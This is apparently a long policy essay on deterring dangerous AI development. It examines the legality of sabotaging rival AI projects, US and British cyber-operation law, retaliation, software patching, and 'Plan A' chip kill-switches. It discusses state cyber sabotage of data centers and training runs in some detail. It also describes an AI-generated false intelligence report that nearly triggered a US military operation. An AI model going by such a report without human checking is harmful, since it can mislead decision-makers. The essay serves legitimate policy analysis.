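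The organization would also have leverage, because like SWIFT it could punish a member by withholding a service, without secret access to anyone's network. The proposal includes several checks. The organization could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safe systems and defences. Member governments would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss the executive. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the heavy industry of recent enemies in the early 1950s. Countries could buy coal and steel elsewhere, but if the organization controlled most frontier computing power, a country it cut off would have few alternatives.

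Scher and colleagues would attract reluctant states with benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, and would use sanctions if necessary. The multi-sovereign proposal calls for more forceful pressure. France, Britain and other European states would announce in advance, in deliberately ambiguous terms, when they would intervene against AI projects outside a cooperative framework. They would start with market restrictions and cyberattacks and could go as far as missile strikes, even on the data centers of an ally such as the United States. The proposal's author calls this a warning, not a threat, because the aim is cooperation that benefits everyone.

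The proposal is compellence in Schelling's terms, and it makes a large demand. The target would have to join a new organization and give up control over most of its frontier computing power, whereas MAIM's proponents ask mainly for restraint and inspection. France would also hold the capacity in its own right, backed by nuclear weapons, though it has no AI project that rivals the American or Chinese leaders. The author is uncertain whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

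## Legal limits on use

If France announced that it might fire missiles at American data centers, as the multi-sovereign proposal recommends, the announcement itself could break international law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat of force as well as its use, so a government may threaten only the force it would have a right to use. Domestic law determines which officials can order an attack and whom they have to tell.

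The legality of an act depends heavily on its details, as three hypothetical cases show. In the first, a state secretly corrupts a rival's training run, so that months of computation produce a poor model but no machine breaks. In the second, it cuts the power to a data center where the rival is training a model. In the third, it threatens to black out a country's power grid unless that country lowers its tariffs. The table gives the likely status of each act under international law. These are judgments, because no international court has yet ruled on a cyberattack between states.

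| Question | Secretly spoiling a training run | Cutting power to a data center | Threatening a power grid over tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it breach the ban on force? | Probably not | Yes if it wrecks equipment or hurts people, otherwise unclear | Yes, if the blackout would |
| Could self-defence excuse it? | Only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent | Only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent | No |
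| Could it answer an earlier breach of law? | Not while building superintelligence is legal | Not while building superintelligence is legal, and never by force | No |
| Is it unlawful intervention? | Disputed, because the saboteur demands nothing | Likely if a demand comes with it | Almost certainly |

### The ban on force

*Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020), by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, is the fullest public account of how American military lawyers apply these rules. The lawyers ask whether a cyber operation causes injury or physical damage that would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. Corrupting a training run would not cause such damage, even if it wasted hundreds of millions of dollars. France took a wider view in 2019, when it declined to rule out that an operation without physical effects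 could be a use of force. Ney warns that the target may see an operation differently from the state that launched it.

Cutting a project's power may or may not count as a use of force. Tripping a switch for a day does little lasting harm, but burning out transformers causes physical damage. If the same power station supplies a hospital and patients die, almost any government would call it force. Placing projects at remote sites, as MAIM's proponents recommend, would therefore remove a legal obstacle to sabotage as well as a practical one.

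Blacking out a whole grid would almost certainly hurt people, so the ban also covers threatening to do it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. But a threat has to be reasonably clear to count as a breach, and a government could hint at blackouts without mentioning them alongside tariffs. A vaguer threat, however, makes it harder for the victim to know what it must do to avoid a blackout.

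The ban on threats of force also applies to MAIM as its proponents describe it. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They present MAIM as a dynamic that may soon exist, based on capabilities and incentives that states already have. That is a fair answer to a charge of warmongering, but a government's hope that it will never carry out a threat of missile strikes does not make the threat lawful. Nuclear deterrence has raised the same legal problem for decades, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice chose not to rule on it as a policy.

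### Whether sabotage is self-defence

Hendrycks and Khoja defended MAIM as self-defence in an exchange with RAND about strategy and fairness. That defence is hard to sustain as a legal claim, because Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States also claims the right to act against an imminent attack, and Ney adds that the force must be necessary and proportionate.

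The traditional test of imminence comes from an 1841 letter by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". American and British lawyers have since argued for a looser test that lets a state act when it has its last chance to stop an attack. Many other governments reject that test.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to sabotage AI projects that they see as "imminent threats to their survival". But a project can threaten a state's survival without being an attack. A company training a model is not attacking anyone, and a rival can gain an enormous advantage without using it. The law has never allowed a state to use force merely because another is growing stronger. If it did, almost any rising power would be a lawful target.

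Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor is the nearest precedent. Israel argued that an Iraqi bomb would threaten its existence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. Frontier AI projects have many more peaceful uses than Osirak did, so the case for striking one would usually be weaker. Governments said much less when Israel bombed the Syrian site in 2007, which suggests that tolerance for such strikes varies with the politics but did not establish a new right to carry them out.

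A government would have a better case for self-defence if it had solid evidence that a rival in the middle of an intelligence recursion planned to use the result to disarm other countries within weeks. American or British lawyers might accept the claim, because there would be an identifiable attack and little time left to stop it. But MAIM's critics say states will lack exactly this evidence, and it would also come late. Hendrycks and Khoja favour earlier red lines because they leave a margin for safety, but acting that early would weaken the legal argument.

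Self-defence fits the danger of losing control of AI even less well, because nobody is planning an attack. The plea of necessity, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, is more promising. It lets a state break an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided it does not seriously harm an essential interest of anyone else. The plea cannot excuse force, but it might conceivably excuse covertly spoiling a rival's training run if the peril were well documented and talks had failed.

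A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped create the danger. If American and Chinese companies are racing each other to superintelligence, neither government is well placed to argue that the race left it no choice. A country with no frontier AI, such as Kenya, could make that argument more credibly but has much less ability to sabotage AI projects.

None of this helps the government with a trade grievance. Self-defence needs an attack and necessity needs a peril, and a tariff is neither.

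### Countermeasures and coercion

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. It must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end once the other state complies. The last condition gives the target the assurance that Schelling considered necessary for coercion, that complying will end the pressure. Traditionally the state must also give notice, though Ney observes that governments disagree about whether this applies in cyberspace when secrecy or speed matters.

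No treaty forbids building superintelligence, so a state that pursues it has committed no breach that would justify a countermeasure. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would make pursuing it a breach for its members. Tariffs can be illegal under trade agreements, but the World Trade Organization has its own procedure for retaliation, and causing a blackout in response would be far out of proportion anyway.

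The rule against intervention bears more directly on coercion. In the 1980s the United States armed rebels in Nicaragua and laid mines in its harbours, and Nicaragua sued. The International Court of Justice held in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system and foreign policy. The court called coercion the "very essence" of unlawful intervention. A state may decide its trade policy freely within the limits of its treaties, so a threat to its power grid over tariffs is close to a textbook case. Britain's attorney general said in 2022 that cutting off essential energy supplies could also break the rule.

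The same judgment also dealt with economic pressure by the United States, which had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo. The court found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries, but it did not treat any of these measures as unlawful intervention. A government may therefore restrict trade to press hard for a trade concession. Withholding AI chips for that purpose is much easier to defend than hacking the data centers that use them.

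Secret sabotage is harder to classify. Ruining a training run without making a threat is brute force in Schelling's sense, so on a narrow reading it is neither coercion nor intervention, while openly threatening to ruin the run would be both. Abecassis's essay for MIRI describes MAIM as using the threat of sabotage "to coerce rivals" into limiting their AI development, and coercion is what makes interference unlawful.

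It seems perverse for a rule to restrict a secret attack less than an open warning, and some governments avoid this result by defining coercion more broadly. Australia includes acts that deprive a state of control over matters that belong to it. Secretly sabotaging a government's own AI project could count as coercion under this definition, but it is doubtful that sabotaging a private company's project would. Ney concedes that governments have not agreed on the rule's scope, even outside cyberspace. He tells military lawyers to be careful even when only a few states have objected to an activity.

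Governments disagree most about intrusions that involve neither force nor coercion. France and many others hold that hacking into computers on their territory violates their sovereignty, whatever the hacker does there. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that no such separate rule exists, and Ney saw too little consistent practice among states to conclude that there is a general ban. Under the British and American views, planting hidden access in a foreign data center and leaving it unused could be lawful.

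That view protects other countries' hackers as well as American ones. In testimony to Congress, *On CYBERCOM Posture*, the Pentagon's top official for cyber policy accuses China of placing disruptive tools inside sensitive American infrastructure (Sutton, 2026). By Ney's reasoning, the United States would struggle to call those tools unlawful until China used them or threatened to. China publicly takes the strict view of sovereignty. It has been reluctant to accept that self-defence and countermeasures apply to cyber operations, arguing that this would turn cyberspace into a battlefield.

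### Who could enforce international law

Nicaragua won its case but gained little from it. The United States refused to take part in the main hearings, withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and in 1986 vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China and Russia have not given general acceptance either. All three countries, along with Britain and France, can veto any Council action against themselves. International institutions therefore have the least power over the states most able to disable other countries' AI.

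International law still influences a government's decisions through its own lawyers. Before an operation, Ney's staff ask where the target is, what it is for, who depends on it, and whether any of those people are civilians. An officer told to black out a city in a dispute over soybeans would have legal grounds to object, and allies asked to help would have grounds to refuse, though neither response would necessarily stop a determined president.

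### American law: approval and notice

The two main routes for secret cyber operations under American law are covert action, usually carried out by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and clandestine military activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* acknowledges that the distinction can cause uncertainty. The choice of route affects which members of Congress learn of an operation, and when.

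Covert action has stricter requirements. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, 50 U.S.C. 3093, requires the president to sign a "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The intelligence committees of both houses normally receive the finding in writing before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can share it with only eight congressional leaders, or give no advance notice and explain why later. A finding cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute, but the provision does not mention international law.

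The statute also allows covert action for purposes other than defence. It defines covert action as activity to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad" while hiding the government's role. A president could sign a finding for economic pressure on a trading partner if he was willing to tell Congress that national security required it.

In the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (10 U.S.C. 394) directs the defence secretary to prepare and, when authorized, conduct cyber operations "to defend the United States and its allies". It allows these operations outside war, for purposes that include deterrence and "preparation of the environment", which means getting into networks before a conflict. It classes clandestine operations as traditional military activity, which is excluded from the definition of covert action, so they need no presidential finding.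 The secretary briefs the armed services and appropriations committees every quarter.

Section 395 of the same title of the U.S. Code also requires written notice of sensitive operations, but allows it to come up to 48 hours afterwards. An operation counts as sensitive if, for example, it has at least a medium chance of provoking political retaliation. Ney considers it unreasonable to read the federal hacking statute as restricting authorized military operations abroad.

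If the CIA secretly sabotaged a training run, the intelligence committees would usually know beforehand, but if the military did it, different committees would usually find out afterward. The same would apply to cutting power to a data center, though prompt notice would be more likely because the risk of retaliation would be higher.

Officials might not have to notify legislators of the tariff threat. This is an inference that officials have not tested in public. The covert action statute exempts traditional diplomatic activities, and a trade negotiator who passes on a threat could claim to be doing diplomacy. Nobody has carried out a cyberattack, so there is nothing to report under section 395. Officials might have approved the hidden access behind the threat years earlier, for another reason. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 did not change the oversight of such preparatory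 operations. Legislators could know that the access existed without knowing that anyone was using it to bargain.

The president can also delegate authority over cyber operations. A directive under President Obama required his specific approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. These included loss of life, serious economic impact on the United States and serious damage to American foreign policy, according to a copy at the National Security Archive. In 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which lets him hand "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for urgent operations. Delegation makes it easier to act against a fast-moving AI project, but it also gives fewer people outside the Pentagon a chance to object.

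### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has said it intends to loosen this system. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that officials planned to re-examine NSPM-13. One person familiar with their thinking said they wanted to "take off the kid gloves". Because NSPM-13 is classified, the public may not find out what the review changed. The administration released the strategy in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* describes a more aggressive posture but says it is unclear whether the administration will ask for new powers.

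On August 12, 2026, the president created a program under which private American companies can hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) requires every operation to have written approval from directors at the Justice and Homeland Security departments. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force. Companies may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they forfeit if they break their contract.

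The memorandum limits whom this authority can target, but less tightly than it first appears. It covers "any foreign group" that commits computer-related crime against American interests and is not part of a foreign government or wholly run by one. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A private Chinese AI company accused of hacking an American one to steal its models could fit that description. Nobody has reported a plan to use the program against such a company, and its stated purpose is to fight fraud and other cybercrime. Still, a government that wanted to disrupt a rival's AI laboratory could describe the operation as law enforcement and avoid having to justify it as self-defence.

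### Rules on disclosing software flaws

An agency that finds a flaw in common software can tell the maker, who will repair it, or keep it secret and use it for spying and attacks. Since 2017 the United States has had a public charter for this decision, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from several departments weigh the flaw's usefulness against the harm if someone else finds it, and they favor disclosure. The charter is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress. It also allows exceptions, including for flaws that the government gets from partners under a secrecy agreement.

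Congress requires an annual report on the process. According to the journalist Kim Zetter, the first unclassified figures showed the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had held back in earlier years. It did not publish how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what proportion it discloses.

Disclosing a flaw limits wider use more thoroughly than most of the other rules do, because a repaired flaw cannot be used against AI laboratories or power stations. But officials decide whether to keep a flaw secret, and their decision does not restrict how an agency later uses it. If they keep one because it gives access to a rival's AI project, an agency could still use it in a trade dispute.

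AI strains the process because a committee that can debate a few dozen flaws a year would struggle with a model that finds thousands. The charter also has no procedure for deciding whether to keep the model itself. Rapid7, a security company, has called for the process to be updated. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) includes an argument that disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort, partly because both the United States and China now use AI to find flaws. The federal government has started one such effort, Gold Eagle. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as a way to coordinate the checking, disclosure and repair of flaws that AI discovers. If Gold Eagle works, more flaws will be disclosed and repaired, leaving fewer for governments to hoard.

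### Britain and China

British law is more open than American law about economic purposes. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, act for national security, against serious crime, or in the interests of the country's "economic well-being" where people abroad are concerned. A minister can authorize acts overseas that would otherwise be illegal. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also requires a judge to approve many hacking warrants, but it mainly covers gathering information, and it requires warrants chiefly for operations with a British connection. Disrupting a data center in Asia would probably need only the minister's signature. A parliamentary committee can examine such operations, usually afterwards. GCHQ's own process for disclosing flaws likewise starts from a preference for telling the maker.

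In China, the armed forces answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission. The country has no public equivalent of the American rules on notifying legislators, and no court that could restrain the leadership. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their software products to a ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, and researchers may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. The state can therefore learn of many flaws before anyone has repaired them. A 2017 law obliges organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, so a Chinese AI company would have little legal basis for refusing to help with sabotage.

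Under MAIM, each government would have to judge the other's promises. Washington could at least point to published statutes that specify who must be told of an operation, but Beijing would have no reason to think that the congressional committees would block one.

### Whether any rule ties a tool to its purpose

No public American, British or Chinese rule confines a hacking capability to the purpose for which a government built it. American law comes closest, through limits on spending. Congress can fund an activity for a stated purpose and refuse to fund others, and intelligence agencies may not spend money on anything Congress has refused to fund. But 50 U.S.C. 3094 lets them move funds to a higher-priority activity if the move also meets an emergent need or makes a program more effective or efficient, and if a senior official notifies the relevant congressional committees. Once an agency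 has built and paid for a tool, using it on a new target may cost almost nothing.

Under covert action law, the president must notify the congressional intelligence committees in writing of any significant change to an approved action, such as one that expands existing authorities or could seriously damage foreign relations if it became public. Redirecting an operation from an AI laboratory to a power grid should count as a significant change. The president does not need the committees' consent, however, and the duty to notify them no longer applies if the military takes over the work as a traditional military activity.

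Congress has meanwhile broadened the military's authority to conduct cyber operations. In 2015 it provided for operations in response to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power. In 2018 it made such responses only one example of a wider mission to defend the country. In 2023 it added operations against Mexican criminal organizations involved in drugs, trafficking or "other illegal activities" across the border. Congress made each change openly, which is a point in the system's favour. The Hoover Institution's *The Domestic Legal Framework* credits legislators with engaging repeatedly and constructively on military cyber operations.

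The Pentagon asks for tools with general uses. Sutton told Congress that cyber capabilities should give the president more options in a crisis, so that the United States can "negotiate from a position of strength". She was talking about responding to adversaries' threats, not about trade. But if Congress pays for general options, an official who uses them in a new kind of negotiation is still using them for their purpose.

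A rule based on purpose is possible in principle. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals unless a state intends them for permitted uses, such as medicine or farming, and holds types and quantities that fit those uses. Inspectors can visit a plant and compare its stocks with its stated business. They could not make that comparison for a flaw in Windows or a model that finds flaws, because the same copy can be used for any purpose and its owner will not let anyone inspect it.

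Secrecy weakens even the rules that exist. Congress waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*. Representative Jim Langevin was more confident after reading it that the necessary checks were in place, so a secret rule is not always lax. But during the wait, the military operated under rules that its overseers could not read. The August 2026 memorandum has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the procedures meant to ensure that companies hack only criminals must follow a classified annex.

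Congress could bar any program to sabotage AI projects from spending its funds on attacks or threats in disputes over other issues. The restriction would have to cover the military as well as the intelligence agencies, and require both to notify Congress of threats as well as attacks. Otherwise, legislators would have to rely on the victim to tell them about a threat, and a government that had given in would have its own reasons to keep quiet.

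## Retaliation, defence and design as limits on use

A president who ignores his lawyers may still hesitate to black out a rival's cities if the rival could do the same to his. Because retaliation doesn't depend on a court or committee, it can restrain even governments that veto every ruling against them. Other limits outside the law arise when engineers repair the flaws an attacker needs, when a tool harms whoever uses it, or when suppliers refuse to help.

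### Retaliation

Fear of retaliation makes a state less likely to carry out a threat, which lowers p in the formula for when a target yields. Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can identify it, can still respond after the attack, and can damage something the attacker values more than what it hoped to gain. The United States and China meet these conditions against each other, at least after a large attack. Kenya might identify its attacker but could do little in response unless an ally acted on its behalf.

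The threat of retaliation also discourages uses of these capabilities that MAIM's proponents would welcome. China has the same reason to fear American retaliation whether it wrecks a data center to prevent superintelligence or to get a tariff lowered, although it would probably accept far greater losses to prevent superintelligence.

Fear of retaliation deters small attacks much less. A state that slows a foreign data center for an afternoon risks little, because the victim may blame a fault and is very unlikely to start a war over a brief slowdown. The state could use such an attack to back a modest demand if it was willing to be identified.

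### Misread attacks

An intruder in a data center's network may be spying, preparing to stop a race to superintelligence, or preparing for war. The early traces look much alike, so the victim's engineers can see what the intruder touched but can't tell why. If the data center also serves the armed forces, its sudden failure during a crisis could look like the start of a military attack. The victim's generals would then have a reason to act before they lost anything else, and a government that disabled the data center only to win a trade concession could start a war.

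Private companies make it harder to tell who is behind an incident. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers, in their reactions to Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way might mistake an accident at an American AI company, like the break-in at Hugging Face, for an operation ordered by the US government.

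A near miss in 2026 bears on this danger, though less directly than its headlines suggest. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model that spring to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), this happened during the war with Iran, and officials discovered the error shortly before the operation was due to begin. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that officials fear "catastrophic miscalculations" as the military adopts more AI.

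Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required American forces to board the ship, China to respond with force, and both governments to keep escalating to nuclear war. The incident also involved no sabotage, no threat and no misread cyberattack, so it is not evidence of how states would react to attacks on AI projects.

The error is relevant because sabotage under MAIM would depend on intelligence, and analysts judging whether a rival had begun an intelligence recursion would probably use AI too. A false report about a training run might be harder to check than one about a ship's cargo. But people caught the error before anyone acted on it, which is a reason to keep people involved in such decisions.

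A government can also exploit the danger of misreading. Schelling described how states compete by raising the risk of a war that neither side wants, each hoping the other will back down first. A coercer might therefore welcome some uncertainty about how far an attack on a data center could escalate. The risk is more useful against a nervous opponent than against one that expects the coercer to back down.

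### Patching

Fixing software flaws protects even countries that cannot retaliate. Once a phone maker fixes a flaw, neither governments nor criminals can use it against an updated phone, whether the phone is in Nairobi or Washington.

Whether AI-assisted patching would shrink the general arsenal depends on two rates. Suppose that each year an agency finds n new flaws and software makers independently repair a fraction d of its secret stock. The stock settles at about n/d, where gains and losses balance. The numbers below are invented.

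| | New flaws a year (n) | Share repaired each year (d) | Stock the agency ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| People search on both sides | 5 | 5% | 100 |
| Only the software makers use AI | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| Both sides use AI | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| The agency's AI is much better | 100 | 50% | 200 |

In the third row, the agency finds flaws four times as fast but ends up with fewer than before, because repairs have sped up tenfold. Software makers have the advantage of holding the original code and being able to search it before they release a product. But AI also writes much new software, which brings new flaws, and a repaired flaw stays useful against machines whose owners have not installed the update, as happened with EternalBlue.

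Slow updates would also affect which targets remained exposed. A well-run technology company can install a patch within hours, but a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and a hospital may own equipment whose maker no longer exists. Faster patching could therefore protect AI companies sooner than the civilian services around them. Fewer cyberattacks would then work, and those that did would be most useful for threatening civilians. Patching would not protect against missiles or bribed employees.

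MAIM makes this worse because it requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, while presumably everyone wants hospitals and power grids to be secure. AI laboratories use much of the same software as everyone else, so a government that reports a flaw to protect its hospitals also protects its rival's AI project. The more seriously a government takes MAIM, the stronger its reason to keep the flaw secret and preserve its access, but secrecy also leaves hospitals exposed, both its own and those in countries with no part in the dispute.

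If AI projects patched all their security flaws, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would come to depend on missiles. States could avoid relying on either missiles or unrepaired flaws by giving each other another way to stop AI projects.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, includes such an arrangement. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, whose announcement calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them to data centers that both can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that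 they could account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

The deal lets companies keep building data centers, so if it collapsed, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. The plan's safeguard is called mutually assured compute destruction, under which each country can destroy the other's new data centers. In a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this. Engineers could design each country's chips to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other country. Alternatively, the United States could put its new data centers in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's sites, though the staff would probably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo recommends doing both, because a country might secretly disable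 the code mechanism, whereas a building in Mongolia is hard to fake.

Both methods are meant to destroy machines without missiles landing near cities. In the terms used for AI safety treaties, the arrangement is an unusual joint off-switch, because either country can act alone but expects to lose its own data centers if it does.

Kokotajlo also addresses demands unrelated to AI, which most writers on AI deterrence ignore. He does not want the major powers to be able to threaten each other's computing power because they dislike a tariff, since "that would be giving them way too much power." His safeguard is that using the switch would also harm whoever used it, so a government should be willing to use it only to stop something even worse, such as a rival's intelligence explosion. For anything less alarming, it would have to rely on ordinary diplomatic pressure, such as Kokotajlo's examples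 of tariffs and exclusion from the Olympics.

If a government values stopping a rival's superintelligence at 100, a tariff cut at 2, and the data centers it would lose to retaliation at 60, it has reason to use the switch to stop the superintelligence but not to win the tariff cut. The safeguard works as long as, for both countries, the loss from using the switch stays between the values of those two goals.

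That loss could be too small to deter one of them. Critics of the plan have pointed out that China might gain from a round of mutual destruction if its economy relied less on AI chips than America's did. They also worry about an unstable leader. Judging from the design, a country might also be able to use the code mechanism for limited coercion. It could send a day's codes a few hours late, blame a technical fault, and mention its trade grievance the following week. If the chips started working again when the codes arrived, the attack would be reversible, which is what makes ransomware profitable. A mechanism that can only destroy chips is therefore less useful for extortion than one that can also pause them.

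### When the switch costs too much to use

The opposite danger is that the switch becomes too risky to use, even against a race to superintelligence. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the data centers that would accumulate under the deal to flammable structures built beside a fire. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day if it broke down in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

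The other country would have to detect the violation and respond within that time. Meanwhile, the violator could be copying its AI models to other sites and moving troops to protect its data centers. A country with intact chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace destroyed data centers, so the plan also lets its rival destroy the factories and robots. By 2040, using the switch would destroy most of the physical economy on both sides.

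Forethought doubts that a government would use the capability to disable a rival's AI projects. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents the first attack. Under Plan A, fear of Chinese retaliation could stop the United States from punishing a Chinese violation, which would protect the country that broke the deal. Destroying each other's chips would also widen the American lead, because both countries would keep some chips in storage, out of the rival's reach, and the United States would have far more of them. China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth, so China in particular would have little reason to go through with it.

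Kokotajlo accepts that a future president might call the other countries' bluff and proceed to superintelligence. He thinks this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had years to study the evidence, and a danger that looked serious enough would still provoke a response.

These objections mostly concern safety, but they also bear on coercion. As economies come to depend on AI, a threat to disable a rival's AI projects becomes harder to believe for any purpose, so it is a poor way to win a tariff cut. But the same dependence increases the damage from a miscalculation. A government that deliberately raised the shared risk of disaster to win concessions, which Schelling called the manipulation of risk, would endanger most of both countries' economies.

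As a possible fix, Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make enforcement believable. If the systems responded only to violations, it would also be an unusually strong barrier to wider use, since no official could order them to attack over a tariff. However, the false report about the Chinese ship is a strong argument against automatic enforcement. Officials caught that error because they had time to look again, and an automatic system would remove that check. Anyone who wanted to ruin both countries could also try to forge evidence of a violation.

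The switch would do little to protect anyone outside the deal from the two countries acting together. In one of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, the American president became a dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world between them. The European players tried to stop it, apparently without much success. The host countries would have some protection, since a host such as Mongolia or Canada could seize the data centers on its territory. Kokotajlo expects this power to help attract hosts. It would give a few smaller countries a similar threat, which they could also use to make demands unrelated to AI.

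### Whether narrow tools replace broad ones

If the United States could stop China's AI projects by withholding a code, it would have less need to hide software in Chinese power stations. It could also report the software flaws it had been saving, because its access would no longer depend on them. A switch built into the chips would thus resolve the patching dilemma, at least for chips that had one.

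Plan A would also make it harder to use superintelligence as a pretext. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish records of their research as it happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments can see what a project is doing. To gain an advantage in another dispute, a government might falsely accuse its rival of starting an intelligence recursion, but it would then have to contradict public records.

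A narrow tool would weaken the case for expanding the general arsenal, but it would do little to shrink the present one. Spies and hackers would still have to search for secret projects, although the AI Futures Project calculates that one using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Each government would also want conventional forces in reserve in case its rival disabled the switches and defended its data centers. Forethought's proposal would reduce that need by barring a country's armed forces from the area around its data centers abroad. Cyber agencies would still be needed for other work, from espionage to supporting armies.

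Tom Davidson, a researcher whose criticisms came up in Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, prefers to stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. He wants to avoid the conditions for a very fast intelligence explosion, but his approach would also leave fewer data centers to threaten. Its main drawbacks are that better software is easier to steal than hardware and may be harder to make safe. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with such a variant.

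A state could also write sabotage software that, like Stuxnet, did no damage unless it reached its intended target, in this case a system that trains AI models. Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea for weapons. They think a geographic limit is more practical than a rule against striking first, because a weapon can detect its location more easily than it can detect whether its owner has been attacked. But a rival could not inspect secret sabotage software, and the programmers who added the restriction could remove it.

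### How a stronger state could bind itself

A country far ahead in AI would have little to fear from retaliation, so its rivals would depend mostly on its promises. Patell and Guest, of the research organizations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable, so that frightened rivals don't start a preventive war. By restraint they mean choosing not to threaten any other country's survival, which they call "trampling", even if AI made it easy. They criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for declaring trust impossible without considering how a state might earn it.

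Patell and Guest identify two main obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. And a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because the prospect of dominance tempts current leaders. They examine four kinds of cost that a state could accept to show good faith. In the table, V is what an aggressive government would gain by breaking its promise later, and m is the size of the cost.

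| Kind of cost | Example | Result if it breaks the promise | Result if it keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public pledge, with a loss of reputation if broken | V − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now, whatever happens | V − m | −m |
| Installment cost | Money owed later, whatever happens | V − m | −m |
| Reducible cost | Assets held abroad, returned only if the promise holds | V − m | 0 |

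With a sunk or installment cost, the government loses m either way, so it is better off by V if it breaks the promise. An aggressive government would accept the cost, wait until it was dominant, and then attack. Tying hands can work only if m is at least as large as V. If V is permanent control of the world, an ordinary loss of reputation is far too small. A reducible cost has the same requirement, assuming, as in the table, that the government recovers all of m if it keeps the promise. But it doesn't depend on voters punishing a leader for breaking a promise to foreigners.

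The same model gives a more hopeful result for lesser abuses, although Patell and Guest do not apply it to them. A tariff concession is worth far less than world domination, so a modest penalty could be enough to deter a government from breaking its promise. If the concession is worth 10 and the penalty for exposure is 20, the government should keep its promise. But the penalty applies only if somebody finds out. If a private threat has a 30 percent chance of becoming public, the expected penalty is 6, which is less than the value of the concession, so the government gains by breaking its promise. A pledge not to use sabotage tools in trade disputes would therefore depend heavily on a duty to disclose threats.

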